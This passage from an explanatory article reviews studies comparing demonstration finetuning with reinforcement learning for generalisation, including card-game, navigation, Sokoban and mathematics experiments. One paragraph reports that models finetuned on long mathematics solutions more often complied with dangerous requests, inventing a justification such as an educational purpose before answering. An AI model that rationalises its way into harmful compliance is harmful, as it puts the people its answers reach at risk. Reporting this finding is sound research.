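A half-known set was hardly better than one with no known claims. The refusals in training also had little effect unless the other responses kept to what the model knew. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to say "I don't know" only if the examples separate what it knows from what it doesn't. (The responses with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, which the researchers didn't control for.)

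An easier approach is to have the base model write the responses itself, on the assumption that it will use only what it knows. This didn't help in Becker and colleagues' test, probably because the base model's responses also contained guesses.

Later stages of training can produce a similar change. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B on the same biographies. After demonstration finetuning, 30.7% of the model's claims were supported and it refused 9 times. The supported share rose to 45.7% and refusals to 200 after DPO, the preference training also used for talkie, and then to 51.8% and 229 after RL.

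## Card games and street navigation: whether a learned rule survives a change of rules

A larger share of OLMo 3's claims were true after each stage that followed demonstration finetuning, and the last of these stages was RL. Many researchers think RL teaches a model skills that carry over to new situations, while demonstrations teach it to repeat its training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this view its slogan. The tool-calling comparisons tested the view on other datasets, which differ from the training data in many ways at once. Chu and colleagues instead changed one rule in each of two tasks.

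### A hand of cards under two rules

In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to combine their values to make 24, using each card once. An ace counts as 1. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt includes the current rule.

One hand in the paper consists of an ace, a three, a king and a six. A formula that solves it under one rule fails under the other:

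| Formula | King counts as 10 | King counts as 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × king − 6 × ace | 24 | 33 |
| (king − ace) × 6 ÷ 3 | 18 | 24 |

A model can fail the test in two ways. It can still count the king as 10 and answer 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, which is correct under the old rule, or it can count the king as 13 and get the arithmetic wrong. The output that Chu and colleagues print for this hand, (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, is the second kind of failure, since it equals 34. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

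A program checks each answer. If the answer is wrong, the model gets an error message and tries again, up to five times. The hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. During RL, a correct formula earns 5 points. A legal formula with the wrong total loses 1, a formula with numbers that aren't in the hand loses 2, and other illegal formulas lose 3.

### Compass directions and turns

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through a simulator built from street views of real cities. A typical direction was "Turn right to face north." In training, the model had to name the compass direction, so the correct command was "north", but in the test it had to name the turn, "right". The commands for moving forward and stopping stayed the same. Since the directions in the printed examples give both the turn and the compass direction, a model could pass much of the test by copying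 the turn instead of the compass direction.

Each task has a version in text and a version with images, in which the model must also recognise the cards or the landmarks.

### Scores under the new rules

Chu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion weights. They first finetuned it on demonstrations under the training rule, then continued from that copy with either more demonstrations or RL, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the new rule:

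| Test | Before | After more demonstrations | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text (hands solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images (hands solved) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In all four tests, RL improved the model's performance and further demonstrations reduced it. But on cards RL gained only three or four points, and the model still failed about 85% of hands. The drop from further demonstrations was most striking in navigation, where the model went from four correct steps in five to almost none.

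The simulator's error handling may explain part of that fall. The example routes start with a turn, and a run ends after two wrong answers. A model that keeps writing "northwest" would never reach the straight stretches, where "forward" is correct under both rules.

Measuring accuracy per step also makes navigation look easier than it is. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route 43% of the time (0.918^10), and a model that gets 45% right would almost never finish. In the version with images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

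Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw. They trained it on black suits and tested it on red ones. RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, and more demonstrations lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained the model in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. Their percentages correspond to 3 completed routes before further training, 14 after RL and 2 after more demonstrations, so more demonstrations reduced the total by only one route.

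Chu and colleagues also tried card-game demonstrations that included mistakes and the checker's messages, and the model still got worse under the new rule. The original demonstrations contained only correct first answers, which might have given RL an unfair advantage, because RL let the model practice correcting itself after the checker's messages. RL improved the score under the new rule by 6 points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but by only half a point when it had one.

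The example prompts for the new card rule also contradict themselves. They first give face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the output format still counts them as 10. If the real test prompts had the same line, the new rule was harder to follow than it should have been, however the model was trained.

### RL without demonstrations, and after too many

When Chu and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and applied RL to Llama directly, every run failed. In one example, the model was given a two, jack, three and king and had to answer in a fixed format. Instead, it began writing a Python program to search all the combinations and ran out of space before finishing. The checker can't find an answer in text like this, so RL had no useful reward. DeepSeek had succeeded with RL alone, and Chu and colleagues attributed the difference to its base model.

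They also started RL from a copy of the model they had finetuned for too long on navigation demonstrations. It got less than 1% of steps right under the new rule, and RL couldn't fix this. Before RL, the model therefore needed enough demonstrations to learn the output format, but not so many that it stopped adapting to the prompt.

### Demonstration finetuning written as RL

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose a mathematical reason for the gap. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied tool calling.) Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a prompt, and let y* be the demonstrated response. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Demonstration finetuning reduces −log P(y*), so each step follows

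∇ log P(y*)

RL raises the average reward, Σ P(y) × r(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient of this sum is Σ r(y) × ∇P(y). Since ∇ log P(y) equals ∇P(y) / P(y), each RL step follows

Σ P(y) × r(y) × ∇ log P(y)

The training program estimates this by letting the model write responses, because the model writes each one with probability P(y). To put the demonstration step into the same form, Wu and colleagues multiply and divide by P(y):

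∇ log P(y*) = Σ P(y) × [1(y = y*) / P(y)] × ∇ log P(y)

Here 1(y = y*) is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for any other, so only the y* term of the sum remains, and P(y) cancels within that term. The bracket takes the place of the reward. Demonstration finetuning is therefore a form of RL in which the reward is 1/P(y*) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for any other response.

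In the card game, this implicit reward is zero for 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 if the demonstration has 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, though the checker would accept both. The reward is also largest for the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.0001 gets 10,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and lead the model to overfit.

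The argument is weaker than it looks. A response with a probability of 0.0001 would get a reward of 10,000 but appear only about once in 10,000 samples, so it contributes as much on average as a likely response. Finetuning also computes the update directly from the demonstration, without needing the model to generate it by chance. Finetuning does differ from RL in giving full weight even to responses the model would hardly ever write. When RL gives a reward of 1 for a correct response, the average push towards that response shrinks with its probability.

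The correction that Wu and colleagues propose multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the model already gives to that token:

loss = −Σ p × log p

The training program treats the first p as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. For a single token, the ordinary loss pushes up the network's score for the right token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and the corrected loss by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p):

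| Probability of the right token | Ordinary push | Corrected push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The corrected loss nearly ignores tokens that surprise the model and treats the likely ones much as before.

Wu and colleagues finetuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before training, 18.0% after ordinary finetuning and 31.6% with the correction. The other four also gained more with the correction than without it.

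Strictly, though, the derivation requires weighting each demonstration by the probability of the whole response, which is tiny for long texts. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability below one in a billion, and the loss is close to zero. When Wu and colleagues weighted by whole response, the average was 15.8%, about the same as with no training. Weighting by token works much better, but the derivation supports it only loosely.

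The correction also predictably makes it harder to teach a model answers it initially gives a low probability. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, the correction shrinks the training update towards it by 99%, so the model's answers change little. On Natural Questions, ordinary finetuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the corrected version lowered it to 30.1%. None of these tests changed a rule after training, so they don't show whether the correction would have helped in the card game.

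### A sentence that never changed

The demonstrations for the card game all contained the same sentence about face cards, so a model could ignore it without doing any worse on them, much as models in earlier experiments relied on planted shortcuts. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that this caused the failure.

They finetuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. As in the original study, the models did well under the training rule and mostly failed under new ones.

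To find out what the models had lost, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program scored the answers by the old one. Only a model that still played well by the old rule would pass, so a model could fail either because it had forgotten how to play or because it followed the prompt.

| Task and model | Training rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the scoring |
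|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Sokoban, Llama | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Cards, Qwen | 61% | 23% | 1% |
| Cards, Llama | 71% | 0% | 68% |

The new rule in the second column is numbered commands for Sokoban and face cards worth 5 for the card game. In three of the four cases, the model played nearly as well as before and ignored the new rule. Qwen followed the new rule some of the time on the card game.

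Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training. In each Sokoban demonstration, four random words stood for the directions, and the prompt said which was which. In the card demonstrations, face cards took several different values, all of them 10 or less. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning before the answer. These are the results on cards, with Qwen's score first and Llama's second:

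| Training | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, answers only | 23%, 0% | 6%, 0% |
| Varied rules, answers only | 71%, 64% | 7%, 6% |
| Fixed rule, with reasoning | 90%, 91% | 86%, 86% |
| Varied rules, with reasoning | 93%, 93% | 89%, 89% |
| RL after a few steps of demonstrations | 80%, 87% | 80%, 76% |

Varying the rule during training taught the models to read it, but hardly helped on Chu and colleagues' test. That test changes the numbers as well as the rule, because values of 11 to 13 never occur in training. The models trained on answers alone also failed when Lin and colleagues included cards worth 14 to 19, which don't require reinterpreting the face cards. There the models struggled with arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers, and written reasoning largely fixed this.

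In Sokoban, models finetuned on reasoning under a fixed rule succeeded only 21% to 22% of the time when the commands were arbitrary symbols. Models also trained on varied commands succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The comparison with RL is less well supported than the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues used average scores on the same tests to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. Their RL run with Llama reached only 43% on Sokoban even under the training rule, so it is a weak baseline. The reasoning in the demonstrations also came from a Qwen3 8B model that they had first trained on each game with RL, and they kept only its correct responses.

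### Testing too early

Developers usually want a different kind of generalisation, in which training on one subject improves a model's reasoning on others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues finetuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then tested them on programming, science and following instructions.

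After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little on some other tests and had become worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that training on demonstrations doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Responses became much longer early in training and then shorter again, and they tended to be longest when scores were lowest. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that the training had failed.

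The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. These are the final scores for Qwen3 14B:

| Finetuning data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long worked solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, without the exploratory reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
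| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The arithmetic game is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game that produced the slogan. Training on long solutions, which included false starts and checks, made the model better at programming and science but slightly worse at following instructions. Training on short human solutions lowered every score. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies of generalisation, including the one by Wu and colleagues, often used data like these short solutions. Ordinary finetuning may therefore have looked worse in those studies than it needed to.

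The gains also depended on the base model. Trained on the same long solutions, Qwen3 14B improved broadly, while the version with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse and kept writing very long responses. Ren and colleagues think the small model copied the length of the solutions without learning to use the reasoning in them.

Some of what carried over from the long mathematics solutions was harmful, since models finetuned on them complied with dangerous requests more often. In 67% of their responses to such requests, the models generated a justification for answering, such as an educational purpose, and then answered. The rate was 31% after training without the exploratory reasoning and 6% for the base model.

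Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO, the RL method from the tool-calling studies, on the same problems and for the same number of updates. The model trained on demonstrations scored higher on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. The two runs used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that demonstrations are better in general.

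### Eight responses to every problem

RL can learn from far more text than finetuning on demonstrations, even when both methods use the same problems. In GRPO the model writes several responses to each problem, while a demonstration set usually contains one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem during RL, and averaged its scores on 12 tests in other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese exam questions.

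They took demonstrations from Qwen3 14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5 7B model that had just finished RL. They began with one correct response per problem and later matched the number of responses in the RL run, about 138,000.

| Training | One response per problem | About 138,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from Qwen3 14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Half from each source | 35.4 | 42.9 |
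| Demonstrations from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3 14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The base model scored 33.8, and RL raised its score to 43.8. With one response per problem, even the best mixture of demonstrations, with 70% from the RL-trained model, reached only 40.1. With 138,000 responses, finetuning on demonstrations matched RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but that lead is about the size of its standard error and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods performed equally well than that demonstrations did better. On a second base model, Qwen3 8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

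Much of RL's original lead came from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%, yet the model finetuned on one Qwen3 14B response per problem scored 1.1%. It probably wasn't answering in the format the test required. Without these two tests, the averages with one response per problem are 44.7 for RL, 43.2 for demonstrations from the RL-trained model and 41.7 for those from Qwen3 14B. RL's lead over the better set of demonstrations shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.6. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore also come from correct formatting.

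About 71% of the 138,000 responses ended in a wrong answer, and adding these wrong responses to the 40,000 correct ones helped. Hou and colleagues had two other models check samples of the wrong responses, and the models rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in 82% to 91% of cases.

Hou and colleagues think a larger set helps because it includes rarer ways of solving problems. They had a model label the methods in each response, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 in all. One response per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight responses per problem covered 132. Models finetuned on more responses also used rare methods more often in the tests. This shows that the models learned these methods, but not how much of the higher average comes from them. To support their explanation, the researchers prove that a very simple network trained on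 demonstrations fails to learn methods that are too rare in the data, while one trained with RL, which rewards all correct answers equally, learns every method.

With the number of updates held roughly equal, several passes over fewer responses did worse than one pass over all of them. But Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. The extra examples in the first study were more answers to the same problems, while those in Ren and colleagues' study were new problems with much longer solutions. Neither result gives a general rule about repetition.

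### What survives of the slogan

Finetuning on demonstrations can teach more than memorisation. With suitable data and enough training, finetuned models followed new rules and improved on subjects outside the training set. But only Lin and colleagues repeated the original kind of test, in which a model must act against a rule it has practised. They confirmed that a model can learn to ignore the stated rule when that rule is the same in every demonstration.

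RL did better with the same fixed rule, likely because it changes the model less and so preserves its existing habit of reading the prompt. The reward can't explain the difference, because while every face card counts as 10, a model that reads the rule and a model that always uses 10 earn the same points. Earlier studies cited by Lin and colleagues found that models stay closer to their starting point in RL than in demonstration finetuning. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model during ordinary finetuning, the model followed new rules better, though varying the prompts helped more. If RL works by preserving existing habits, that would also explain why it couldn't fix the navigation model that had trained on too many demonstrations, since that model had already lost the habit of reading the prompt.

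RL also produced most of the good demonstrations. In the best mixture that Hou and colleagues tested, 90% of the responses came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems. Finetuning on 138,000 responses from Qwen3 14B alone raised the score only 3 points above the base model's. Demonstrations could teach a model what another had learned through RL, but a developer would have had to run RL first to get them.

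Finetuning on the stronger model's responses may have worked poorly partly because they were less like the base model's own writing. The RL-trained model started from the same base model, so its responses probably contain fewer tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. Ordinary finetuning makes its largest updates on such tokens. The length of training could matter too, since Hou and colleagues made a single pass through the data in their main experiments, while Ren and colleagues got broad gains from another model's solutions only after several passes.
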